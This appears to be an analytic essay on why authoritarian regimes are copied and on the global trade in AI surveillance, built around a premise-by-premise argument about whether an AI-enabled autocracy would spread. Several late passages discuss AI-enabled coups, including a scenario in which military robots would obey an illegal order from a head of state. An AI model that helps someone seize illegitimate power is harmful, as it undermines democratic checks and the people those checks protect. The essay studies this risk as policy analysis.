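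Dreher's distinction between the man and the model is convenient, but it may be partly right, since a slump can bring down any government. Cronyism is harder to separate from a system in which the ruling party controls prosecutors and most of the press, because part of their job is to expose it. A careful learner would have thought less of the model as well as the man.

Some people who wanted Orbán to lose also doubt that his defeat discredits his ideas. In *Orbanov pad i uspon Evrope*, first written for *Foreign Affairs*, Krastev (2026) regards the result as an evolution of Orbán's kind of nationalism. Magyar benefited from anti-establishment feeling that could help populists in other countries. AlterNet's *Trump's far-right allies refuse to give up despite humiliating setback* reports that Cas Mudde, who studies the far right, warns that it is not going away. Orbán announced in September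 that he was back (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026, *Viktor Orbán is back*).

The organisations have suffered more than the ideas. In June the new parliament passed a constitutional amendment to dismantle the patronage system that had paid for the Danube Institute and similar bodies. Dreher is moving to Vienna. Goodman still expects the thinkers who gathered in Budapest to keep their influence in American politics.

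Viktor Orbán's ally and former political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), has drawn a harsher lesson. He toured the United States in September and told Thies (2026), in *A Warning From Hungary*, that Magyar's government was purging conservatives and that American conservatives must protect their power to govern. The new government would call the same measures a restoration of the rule of law. Followers who accept Balázs Orbán's account would conclude that Viktor Orbán's mistake was to leave it possible to remove him from office.

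### El Salvador's crackdown and its imitators

El Salvador offered foreign politicians the most dramatic success of the four. After gangs killed at least 86 people in three days in March 2022, President Nayib Bukele suspended constitutional rights and sent in the army. Police and soldiers arrested more than 8,500 people in two weeks and almost 80,000 by 2024, over 1% of the population. The gangs, which had extorted money from about 70% of businesses, practically disappeared within a year. Arbitrary arrests were widespread and prisoners were tortured, but Bukele's approval rating rose to 90%.

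In *The Bukele Model*, Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara (2024) ask whether others could repeat this. Earlier harsh crackdowns in Latin America nearly always failed, because gangs fight back when the state attacks them without conditions. Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara think Bukele's crackdown succeeded for two reasons that a visitor to San Salvador would not see.

The first was political. Bukele's party had replaced the attorney general and the top constitutional judges in 2021, and by the end of that year no institution could stop him. Dismantling democracy allowed Bukele to carry out the crackdown, although many people assume the reverse. LASA Forum's *Future-Proofing Authoritarianism Through Constitutional Means* dates the end of Salvadoran democracy to 1 May 2021, almost eleven months before the emergency.

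The second was partly luck. Since 2019 the government had been secretly bargaining with the gangs, which kept murders down in return for better prison conditions and other favours. The gangs' imprisoned leaders stopped appointing deputies on the streets, so nobody could organise resistance once the state cut off the leaders' communications. Bukele had also announced two crackdowns during the pact and dropped both within days. Many gang members probably expected a third short one and hid.

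Praise for Bukele spread quickly. In a 2023 survey of 17 Latin American countries, respondents gave him the highest average rating, 6.8 out of 10, followed by Joe Biden with 4.9. Politicians in Ecuador, Argentina and Chile presented themselves as local Bukeles. But praise for Bukele did not reliably predict who would adopt his methods. Jan Topić, Ecuador's self-styled Bukele, lost the 2023 election to Daniel Noboa, who had distanced himself from Bukele's hard line. Noboa declared a state of emergency much like El Salvador's within two months of taking office.

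Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara counted two countries, Honduras and Ecuador, that had adopted Bukele-style crackdowns by mid-2024. The table compares these crackdowns with El Salvador's. The arrest rates assume populations of about 10 million for Honduras and 18 million for Ecuador.

| | El Salvador | Honduras | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2022 | Late 2022 | January 2024 |
| Checks on the president | Almost none | Congress outside the president's control | Opposition in control of the assembly, and legal limits on emergencies |
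| Arrests per 100,000 people | About 1,220 in two years | About 20 in the first year | About 60 in two months |
| Early results | Gangs almost eliminated | Fewer murders overall, but extortion up 11% | Murders fell at first, while extortion and kidnapping soared |

Neither Ecuador nor Honduras matched the scale of El Salvador's crackdown. In the first two months, Ecuador arrested about a third as many people as El Salvador did, though its population is nearly three times as large. In Honduras, armed clashes between criminals and the state rose by 45%. Murders there fell, but most of the drop was in killings over private quarrels rather than gang killings, so the crackdown may not have caused it.

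Governments that copied El Salvador's crackdown have continued to struggle. Ecuador had a record number of murders in 2025. Noboa won a full term that April, but in November voters rejected his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. In the same month Hondurans voted out the party of Xiomara Castro, the president who had begun their crackdown. Costa Rica, one of the region's most secure democracies, has since started building a high-security prison modelled on El Salvador's, but adopting this tool has not changed the country's regime.

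*The Fragility and Appeal of Authoritarianism in El Salvador*, from Stanford's CDDRL, describes the emulators as leaders with authoritarian ambitions. Castro doesn't fit that description well. She came to power by defeating an authoritarian government and turned to Bukele's methods when her popularity began to fall. Fear of crime was also common in much of the region. In 2023, 70% of Mexicans, 63% of Costa Ricans and 62% of Chileans named crime or violence as a top concern, according to CSIS's *The Burgeoning Regional Appeal of Mano Dura Crime-Fighting Strategies*. Some governments would have sent in the army even if Bukele had never taken office, as several had done in the 2000s.

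Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara think enthusiasm for Bukele's crackdown may fade as the copies fail, which is how policy fashions often end, but they expect voters to keep demanding tough measures for as long as crime stays high. They worry most that a crackdown like Bukele's will probably fail unless the president first removes the checks on presidential power. Bukele made the same point on the night of his re-election in 2024, when he asked supporters whether the government could have beaten the gangs with the old attorney general and the old constitutional court. A foreign leader whose own crackdown had just failed might find that argument persuasive.

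### What the admirers took home

| Exemplar | Main followers | What they copied | What happened to their regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | China, Rwanda | Savings fund, industrial park, investment agency, official training | Both were already autocracies |
| China | Ethiopia, Kenya | Parts of a wider Asian approach to planning and industry | Ethiopia was already autocratic; Kenya added checks on its president |
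| Hungary | Poland, American conservatives | Control of courts and public media in Poland; policies and campaign themes in the United States | Poland became less democratic until voters removed the government; in the United States, Hungary's influence is hard to separate from domestic causes |
| El Salvador | Honduras, Ecuador | States of emergency, mass arrests, high-security prisons | Neither president gained Bukele's control |

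In all four cases, foreign leaders copied the rhetoric most widely, because that was easy to do. They copied policies that solved a problem they already had. Elected leaders found the regime itself hardest to copy, because they needed majorities and cooperative judges and police chiefs. Kaczyński lacked the votes to change the constitution, and Castro and Noboa faced legislatures they did not control. None of the four models gave foreign leaders a way to do without such people. An AI autocracy might offer one, at least where soldiers and officials are the obstacle.

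These four countries are also a biased sample. Researchers study them because foreigners admired them, so they should have been copied more than an ordinary successful autocracy. Vietnam, for example, has grown quickly under one party since the late 1980s, but hardly any foreign leader has promised to follow it. Even the four famous regimes spread little, which is evidence against strong contagion. But a list of admired countries would also miss less visible borrowing. Bangladesh and Nepal were early to restrict NGOs, for example, though nobody speaks of a Bangladeshi model.

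The sample is also very small. Only five of the eight followers in the table had competitive elections to lose. Even if each of them had a one-in-four chance of copying its exemplar's regime outright, which would be alarmingly high, there would still be about a 24% chance that none would do so (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24).

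## AI surveillance abroad: imitation or purchase

Few leaders have managed to copy a foreign regime, but governments worldwide have bought AI surveillance systems from abroad. This trade is the closest available evidence of how an AI autocracy's methods might spread, because the largest seller is China, the country that comes closest to being an AI autocracy. The evidence is ambiguous, since a government can buy Chinese cameras without wanting to be like China.

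### Who sells and who buys

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues built their own record of the trade for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They first confirmed 313 deals from the 1,300 references in a 2019 report by Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the report, and of surveillance companies from a financial database. Software picked out the buyer, the seller and the year, and research assistants checked each deal. The latest version, from April 2025, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136.

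China made 250 of these deals, only 15% of the total, and the United States made 215. China's lead is clearer in the number of customers, since it sold to 83 countries and the United States sold to 57. China also sold the most "smart city" systems, which typically connect cameras across a city to a command centre. Germany sold the second most.

The data come largely from companies' own announcements, so they would miss a secret sale to a security service. They also include sales between private firms, and they show how many deals were made but not how many cameras were sold. They give contract values for only about 5% of deals, with a median of roughly $22 million for both Chinese and other sellers.

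The table gives the average number of deals per country among the 100 largest economies. Strong democracies are those that score at least 7 on the Polity scale. The other group combines autocracies with weak democracies, so the results do not describe autocracies alone.

| Seller | Strong democracies (48 countries) | Autocracies and weak democracies (52 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
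| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought twice as much surveillance AI overall as autocracies and weak democracies, probably because they are richer, but they bought less of it from China. To account for such differences, the researchers compared surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technology, such as robots, and controlled for distance and the size of each economy. Relative to that other trade, an autocracy or weak democracy was 22 percentage points more likely than a strong democracy to buy surveillance AI from China. None of China's other advanced exports went disproportionately to such regimes, and neither did American surveillance AI.

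The 2025 version of Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) adds a test of purchases from all sellers together. It finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI relative to other advanced technology, by 3.3 percentage points for any given seller and buyer. But these regimes are also 3.8 points less likely to import the other technology. The two figures almost cancel out, so across all sellers these regimes are about as likely to buy surveillance AI as comparable strong democracies are. They differ mainly in buying less of the other advanced technology and in buying more of their surveillance AI from China.

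The two versions otherwise use the same data and reach the same main estimates. The 2023 version reports that 44% of Chinese deals went to autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 24% of American deals. The 2025 version omits these shares, and the averages in the table imply that China's was about 60%.

The Chinese state's own demand is a likely reason for the difference between the two sellers. In earlier work, the same researchers found that Chinese companies that won police contracts gained access to government data, developed new products and became more likely to export. Export bans by American companies do not explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced restrictions, the first of them in 2018, and China's exports already leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies before then, though less strongly.

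### Purchases in years of unrest

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy AI surveillance technology from China in years when they had unrest at home. One standard deviation more unrest raised the chance of a deal in the same year by about 7 percentage points, or by 9 to 10 in estimates that allowed for each country's own trend. Purchases did not build up before the unrest and were not clearly higher one or two years after it. The pattern did not appear in strong democracies or in purchases from the United States.

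Beraja and colleagues take the timing as a sign that unrest causes purchases. That is plausible, but yearly data cannot show which came first within a year, and the estimates are imprecise (the 7-point figure has a standard error of 4). Their measure of unrest, drawn from a database of news events, is also very broad. It counts investigations, threats and coercion as well as protests, and one of their examples is a headline about police in Laos arresting eight activists. Some of the "unrest" may therefore be the government's crackdown, and the purchase may be part of that crackdown.

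Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in construction did not. Governments under pressure seem to acquire whatever might help them stay in control, including surveillance AI.

Elections also deteriorated more in the countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The researchers compared an index of electoral quality at the start and end of the period in 46 autocracies and weak democracies. Each additional standard deviation of purchases in years of high unrest was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points. This is a large fall, since the average strong democracy scores only 0.7 points higher than the average autocracy or weak democracy.

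They suggest that a government's move towards tighter control may lead to both the purchases and the worse elections, and they do not claim that the equipment caused the decline. Their figures for American technology support this reading. Buying American surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a decline of about the same size, though the estimate is less certain. If Chinese systems spread a Chinese way of governing, the decline associated with American ones should probably have been smaller.

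Among these countries, 5 of the 23 that bought little Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became consolidated democracies, compared with 1 of the 21 that bought more. If the purchases had no effect, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still appear by chance about 11% of the time.

### Who starts a deal

Much of the evidence suggests that buyers' demand helps explain the spread of Chinese surveillance technology. *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (Greitens 2025), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, distinguishes two kinds of buyer. Autocrats want help staying in power. When Xi Jinping visited Vietnam in December 2023, for example, the two governments explicitly agreed to cooperate in protecting regime security, including against "color revolutions". Other governments want to reduce violent crime, and China is often the partner that can help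 them quickly and cheaply. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens 2020) found that countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were both more likely to adopt Chinese platforms.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, also find that demand matters most. They studied 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Large, poor countries and those that already received Chinese aid were the most likely recipients. After accounting for such factors, they found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive equipment. An article in the security journal War on the Rocks argues that local politics matters more than Chinese grand strategy, both for demand and for how governments use the technology.

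China does a great deal to encourage demand for its surveillance technology. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), a report for the US Congress-funded National Endowment for Democracy, describes free trials, subsidised prices and state loans for surveillance purchases. Ecuador paid for its equipment with oil. Carter and Carter cite Feldstein's finding that Huawei pitches its systems to national security agencies with subsidised finance from China's Exim Bank. They add that Huawei's telecommunications equipment can be up to 30% cheaper than its competitors'.

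Training usually comes with the equipment. In 2024 China's minister of public security announced that the country would train 3,000 foreign police officers over the following year. According to research summaries accompanying the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), China has signed at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006 and has built police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan. Costa Rica is a democracy, so China does not give police training help only to autocracies.

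In a working paper, Greitens and Edward Goldring find that the best predictor of which countries received Chinese surveillance technology is a strategic partnership with China. Both governments have to agree to a partnership, so this fits demand from the recipient and promotion by China equally well. However, Beraja and colleagues find that Chinese aid does not explain why autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI from China. The 2023 version of their paper finds that voting with China at the United Nations does not explain it either. If China were mainly supplying surveillance to reward its friends, aid and votes should have mattered more.

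Venezuela's "fatherland card" involved both export and emulation. The national identity card records people's voting, party membership and medical history, among other things. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, supplied servers for the database and developed the card's payment system. Venezuelan officials had seen a system of control in China and wanted one for themselves. "What we saw in China changed everything," recalled a Venezuelan technical adviser who later objected to the project. In Ecuador, by contrast, financing may have been the deciding factor.

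The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem and the Global Spread of Its Tools* (2022) similarly describes governments as having their own local ambitions, while Chinese promotion shapes what they adopt. Trade statistics cannot separate the two influences, because they record a subsidised purchase the same way as an unprompted one.

They also cannot show whether buyers are learning from China's experience. Governments facing unrest turned to Chinese suppliers rather than American ones, which could mean they had noticed how China handles its own protests. But Chinese companies may just have been cheaper and asked fewer questions.

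### What happens after the sale

Carter and Carter provide the best evidence that the equipment increases repression. They used data from countries without Huawei projects to predict how each recipient would have developed without the equipment, then compared the prediction with what happened. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased after a transfer, by between 20 and 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of the gap. The effects took a year or two to appear and then lasted.

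Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect, nor did the general spread of internet access. This makes it less likely that the experts who rate repression gave countries worse ratings simply because China was active there. Still, a ruler who had already decided on a crackdown might order Huawei equipment to carry it out, and researchers could not detect that from other countries' data. Also, most of the equipment was for telecommunications, not AI.

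The study found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, and suggests that courts, independent media and civil society limit what governments can do with the technology. But some of its estimates are too imprecise to rule out harm. For transfers of at least $250,000, the estimated rise in social media monitoring is 0.21 in democracies and 0.28 in autocracies, a difference well within the margin of error. Democracies with weaker courts, media and civil society were more likely to shut down the internet and monitor social media after receiving Huawei equipment.

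Governments that buy surveillance tools often need help using them. In 2018 Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader, and then asked Huawei engineers who shared their office to help them operate it. Engineers also helped Zambia's security forces intercept journalists' messages, though Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, still lost the 2021 election. Feldstein has documented several governments that had difficulty using the surveillance tools they imported.

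In *Not All Roads Lead to Moscow*, Daminov argues that a general problem for authoritarian diffusion is that weak states may copy a law or a technical system and then lack the money or expertise to make it work. The study compared digital repression in Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, drawing on 26 interviews, and then tested the argument on worldwide data for 2003 to 2021. How much a country took from foreign examples depended on its state's capacity. Kyrgyzstan copies far more Russian legal text than Kazakhstan does, but that does not mean it can run the same surveillance.

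Weber thinks such obstacles are smaller than sceptics believe. In 2019 the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that Chinese-style systems were too expensive for most regimes, and that Russia's approach, which relied more on laws and intimidation, would spread more easily. Weber replies that even Zimbabwe and Uganda found the money. Uganda signed a $126 million contract with Huawei for facial recognition in 2019.

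Other sceptics say that Chinese surveillance depends on an organisation of police and informers that few countries could reproduce. Weber points out that East Germany had one agent for every 6.5 people if part-time informers are included, whereas China a decade ago had roughly one uniformed officer for every 700. The comparison is uneven because it counts informers in East Germany but only uniformed police in China. East Germany's huge apparatus also did not save its regime in 1989. But Weber's main point, that a government does not need to match China to frighten people away from a demonstration, is persuasive.

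### Building a counterpart at home

A government that builds its own version of a foreign system can provide better evidence of emulation, because no foreign company has sold it the idea. Russia is the most important case. A 2019 law required internet providers to install equipment that lets the state regulator filter or slow traffic centrally. In 2025 the government chose Max, an app made by the Russian company VK, as the national messenger and required sellers to install it on new phones. Max combines messaging with payments and government services, so commentators have often compared it to China's WeChat.

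Russian officials knew about the Chinese systems. At meetings in 2017 and 2019, they asked Chinese counterparts for advice on blocking censorship-evasion tools and regulating messaging apps, according to leaked records that Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty published in 2023. But Russia also had its own reasons to act. It had tried and failed to block the messenger Telegram in 2018, and after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 it had much more to censor. It also had to impose controls on a network that had developed largely without them, while China had built its filters early. China was probably a source of advice and encouragement, but the evidence does not show that Russia would have left its internet alone without the Chinese example.

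Moscow's facial recognition system, Sfera, has even less of a visible link to China. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes it as the work of Russian public-private partnerships. The authorities introduced it as a convenient way to pay on the metro. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and they arrested some past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. Officials with cameras in metro stations and a protest movement to suppress could easily think of this without a foreign example.

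Greitens notes that Russian companies also export surveillance technology, sometimes to countries that have bought from China. Autocrats who admire neither country can therefore choose between suppliers.

Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia have pursued gateways that would route all international internet traffic through a point the government controls. Weber sees a Chinese pattern in these plans, and they do resemble China's "Great Firewall". But the idea of a single controlled gateway is so general that the resemblance doesn't show where a government got it.

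### The same features in different regimes

Sania and colleagues compared Sfera with five other AI systems to see whether the features that help rulers abuse them depend on the type of regime. They expected large differences. The other systems were:

- Flock Safety's licence plate cameras in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom
- SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam developed to detect welfare fraud
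- Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang use to monitor the Uyghur minority

A comparison of surveillance systems, each traced from the original idea to its current use, found that features that strengthened coercion, weakened accountability or singled out minorities did not depend on regime type. Systems in both democracies and autocracies combined data from many sources, reused administrative records for policing, or relied on safeguards that users could ignore. Flock Safety's customers include businesses and residents' associations, and informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws. The Xinjiang platform collects data with advanced methods but uses simple rules to select people for detention, so mass repression did not require sophisticated AI.

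The comparison covers only six systems, which the researchers chose partly because English-language sources described them. They looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. The comparison therefore shows that similar tools exist under different regimes, but not that they do equal harm. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six, Amsterdam's, after audits found that it was biased. This is consistent with Carter and Carter's view that institutions limit what a government can do with a tool.

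Democracies have ordinary reasons to buy surveillance AI. Brookings (2022) notes that it can reduce police workload and help solve crimes, though it can also violate rights and reinforce biases. Of the 100 largest economies in Beraja and colleagues' data, 92 had imported surveillance AI, so at least 40 of the 48 strong democracies in that group had done so. A purchase alone is therefore almost no evidence about what kind of regime a country has.

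Buying surveillance technology is more worrying when the government is also weakening the institutions that could restrain its use. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei equipment in Carter and Carter's data. In 2018 its president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other parts of the government. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. Uganda's government broke existing privacy laws when it spied on Bobi Wine, and nobody was able to stop it.

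## Would an AI autocracy be copied? The argument premise by premise

Governments that buy surveillance equipment still need people to watch the screens, make the arrests and obey orders. No autocracy can yet do without most of these people, so a forecast of whether other countries would copy one that did has to rest on an argument. Evidence from older cases supports some steps of that argument much better than others.

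Suppose that an AI-enabled autocracy has lasted for ten years and that its country has prospered. The argument for contagion then has five premises:

1. Influential people abroad credit the success to the regime, and not just to AI, which a democracy could also use.
2. Some people with the power to change their own country's regime expect to gain by copying it.
3. They have the chips, models, data and competent officials they need, or can get them.
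4. Fear, opposition at home and pressure from abroad do not stop them.
5. At least some of them would not have done it if they had had cheap AI but no example to follow.

All five premises have to hold in the same country for the exemplar to have caused a new AI-enabled autocracy there. Strong contagion would require all five to hold in each of many countries.

### Premise 1: the regime gets the credit

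*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes a state that has automated much of its administration, policing and justice. It might appear to have less crime, less petty corruption, higher tax revenue and better public services. A visiting minister would struggle to tell how much of this came from the software and how much from the government's power to install it without consulting anyone.

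To judge an AI autocracy fairly, observers should compare it with a democracy that uses the same AI. If the autocracy grew by 6% a year and similar democracies with AI grew by 5.5%, a careful observer would attribute at most half a percentage point of that growth to the regime. American companies make the strongest public AI models, so the best-known AI boom might well be in a democracy. Democracies also use AI in policing. Sania and colleagues note that several American police departments have adopted predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime.

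However, a country can lead in AI and still be slow to use it in government. The United States has no clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy, according to Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, and its federal structure and public beliefs about what government should be able to do make it harder to develop one. An autocracy with weaker AI might automate its ministries sooner, and foreign officials would then have some reason to credit the regime for this.

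Rulers who mainly want to stay in office would need little persuading, because no democracy can guarantee them that, however good its AI. Premise 1 is therefore strong for these rulers but doubtful for those who want growth.

### Premise 2: the people who could copy it would gain

A ruler would gain most, because AI could replace the people whose cooperation every ruler now needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that AI officials, if the ruler really controlled them, would not build their own power bases, take bribes or refuse orders out of conscience. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that leaders who try to seize power today can't do it too openly, because they need an ideology or a plausible excuse to keep their supporters together, but that with loyal AI they could be much more brazen.

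But those supporters would also see from a successful AI autocracy that they could become dispensable. Business owners would have as much to lose as generals and officials, because they have influence only while a government needs their taxes and the jobs they provide.

The first AI autocrat might automate the army by presenting this as modernisation. Later ones would have to deal with generals who had seen automation lead to autocracy and might therefore resist it.

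Generals might go along with a coup even if they would all be better off refusing. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that officers in a coup mainly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Each does what they expect the others to do, so a small part of the army can take over if it convinces the rest that the outcome is settled. Plotters sometimes call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A successful AI autocracy might make officers elsewhere expect the next attempt to succeed, but it might also give them a shared warning that makes it easier to object.

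The order of events matters too. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with their rule. Sufficiently powerful AI might replace people who refuse to cooperate, but a ruler who alarms the army before machines can do its work is as exposed as the officers in Ghana were. The imitators most likely to succeed would automate gradually, perhaps starting with border patrols and tax offices, and keep the support of people who gain at first, such as intelligence chiefs and the heads of local AI companies.

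Some rulers might doubt that they would gain at all. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Hackers and AI agents can attack from a distance, and the police cannot intimidate software. A regime that justifies itself by economic growth is also in danger when growth stops. These are real weaknesses, but a 65-year-old president may not care much about the long term. He or she would also find the warning less convincing after watching another ruler thrive for ten years.

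### Premise 3: they would be able to copy it

Most governments can already buy AI surveillance, so the technical barriers matter mainly for replacing soldiers and officials.

Few organisations can build the most advanced AI. According to Forethought, only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, as of April 2025. Forethought also cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over $1 billion by the start of 2027. It expected the number of leading projects to shrink further, and expected these projects to keep their most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, to themselves.

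Chips are scarce even for China, which Perry World House ranks second in AI. The United States restricts China's access to American AI chips, so China is building up its own chip industry. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A country with no chip industry would have little hope of training a leading model on its own.

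But an imitator could use somebody else's model. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest public models. That lag might matter in a war between great powers, but it would hardly matter to a ruler whose opponents are student protesters. The United States is also promoting its models abroad, in some cases with the hardware to run them. If it refused to sell chips to a dictator, Chinese chips might be good enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported.

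Robots are a bigger obstacle. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running three thousand robots, roughly the number of soldiers in a few battalions, around the clock would cost about $470 million a year at $18 an hour and $26 million at $1. Almost any government could afford the lower figure, but today's robots could not replace soldiers at either price.

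A successful AI autocracy might not want to share its tools. A neighbour with the same automated army would be a threat, and a regime that owed its strength to better AI would have good reason to keep its lead. It might instead sell weaker tools that it could switch off, which would make the buyer dependent on it.

Secrecy would slow imitators down but probably not stop them. 80,000 Hours notes that a totalitarian government could re-invent, buy, copy or steal the technology it needed. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A successful AI autocracy could prevent distillation only by keeping foreigners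 from using its models at all.

Competent administration is harder to steal. A surveillance system needs accurate records, maintenance and people who act on its warnings, and weak states have struggled with all of these. AI might eventually do much of this work. If it does, poor administration would stop protecting a country from AI autocracy at about the time its ruler no longer needed human officials.

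### Premise 4: nothing would stop them

80,000 Hours thinks a dictator would probably fail to entrench totalitarian rule, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. It suggests counting a large part of NATO countries' military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, as a defence against totalitarianism. But that spending mostly deters attacks, and a small country that automates its own police threatens nobody abroad. Governments that restricted NGOs also found that other countries tolerated a good deal. Countries that supply chips and models have more leverage than foreign armies, but only if the United States and China both refuse to sell.

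People at home have more reason to resist. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on the government. Until the system worked, though, people could still strike, go to court or, in a democracy, vote the government out. Ord, quoted in an 80,000 Hours profile, says the internet and encrypted messages have given rebels new tools too. Ord thinks the balance might hold or shift towards freedom, but sees a credible chance that it will shift towards control.

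A successful AI autocracy could also make resistance easier to organise in other countries. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that government AI serve no party's interests. It warns that in an arms race people could easily dismiss the risk of coups as speculative. That would be harder once a ruler somewhere had used loyal AI to hold power. Fear of a foreign political model strengthened some democracies between the wars, though it helped to end others.

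Such safeguards would do little in an existing autocracy, because its ruler could ignore or repeal them. Premise 4 is therefore much weaker for democracies with independent courts and parliaments than for the 92 autocracies, where hardly anyone could block the ruler's plans except the people who carry them out.

### Premise 5: the example would make a difference

AI would appeal to rulers even if they had no successful AI autocracy to copy. Sania and colleagues describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. Forethought thinks heads of state would push for AI systems that obey them in order to get their policies carried out, even if they had no plan to seize more power. Governments would also automate to save money, since AI systems can work without rest and may eventually cost less than officials. Many countries could therefore become AI-enabled autocracies one small step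 at a time, without their leaders copying anyone.

A successful AI autocracy would mainly reduce the personal risk for rulers who copied it. Someone who tried to replace the army and failed could end up in prison or dead. Cheaper robots would not reduce that risk, but seeing another ruler survive for ten years might. The example would also show which steps to take first and how other governments react.

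Premises 3 and 5 are in tension. If the technology were easy to copy, most interested rulers would have it within two or three years, long before anybody could point to ten years of success. If it were very hard to copy, the first AI autocracy would have plenty of time to impress foreign rulers, but they couldn't follow its example. The example would matter most if the technology stayed scarce for a decade and then became easy to copy.

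Contagion could also matter by bringing adoption forward. If ten countries became AI-enabled autocracies in 2040 instead of 2050, a count in 2060 would show no contagion. But people in those countries would have lost ten years of freedom, and opponents of autocracy would have had ten fewer years to put safeguards in place.

### Copying out of fear

Fear of falling behind an AI autocracy is a reason to copy it that does not depend on premises 1 and 2. Leaders might think the regime is a disaster for its people, expect no benefit for themselves, and still decide that being weaker would be too dangerous for their country. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which examines how states might compete over very advanced AI, argues that such competition comes from the need for security, not a desire to dominate.

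Historical evidence suggests that insecurity speeds up the spread of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated, and attributes this to their wish to avoid attack or coercion. By that reasoning, an AI autocracy with several rivals of similar strength would provoke more defensive copying than one far stronger than every other state.

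The study is about technology, however, and a country can copy a rival's weapons without copying its regime, as the United States and Britain did throughout the Cold War. A democracy afraid of an AI autocracy would likewise want to copy its drones but not its political system.

Defensive copying could still lead to autocracy if democratic checks became a military handicap. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that countries relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind those that give AI more power. A parliament that insisted on human approval for every strike might then face pressure to drop that requirement.

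A democracy could also acquire the main tool of an AI autocracy by accident. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robots to replace its soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The country remains a democracy, but some of its robots would obey an illegal order, including one that could help in a coup.

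An AI autocracy would not need to prosper to have this effect. If it were poor but heavily armed, its neighbours might copy it out of fear even if few admired it, and agreements to limit military AI would do more to stop them than news of its economic failures.

### Twenty candidate states

The following numbers are invented. Twenty states might become AI-enabled autocracies over the next two decades. Twelve are already autocracies and eight are weak democracies. For each of them,

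chance of adoption = chance that leaders want it × chance that they can build it × chance that nothing stops them

If an AI autocracy succeeds, leaders elsewhere have a 50% chance of wanting one (premises 1 and 2). The chance that they can build it (premise 3) is 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance that nothing stops them (premise 4) is 50%.

Premise 5 depends on how many leaders would have wanted an AI autocracy without seeing the example. The table compares a weak example with a strong one. In the weak case, cheap AI alone would have given each leader a 40% chance of wanting an AI autocracy, and in the strong case only 10%. Each figure in the table is the expected number of adopters among the twenty.

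| Chance that they can build it | With the exemplar | Without it, if the example is weak | Added by a weak example | Without it, if the example is strong | Added by a strong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

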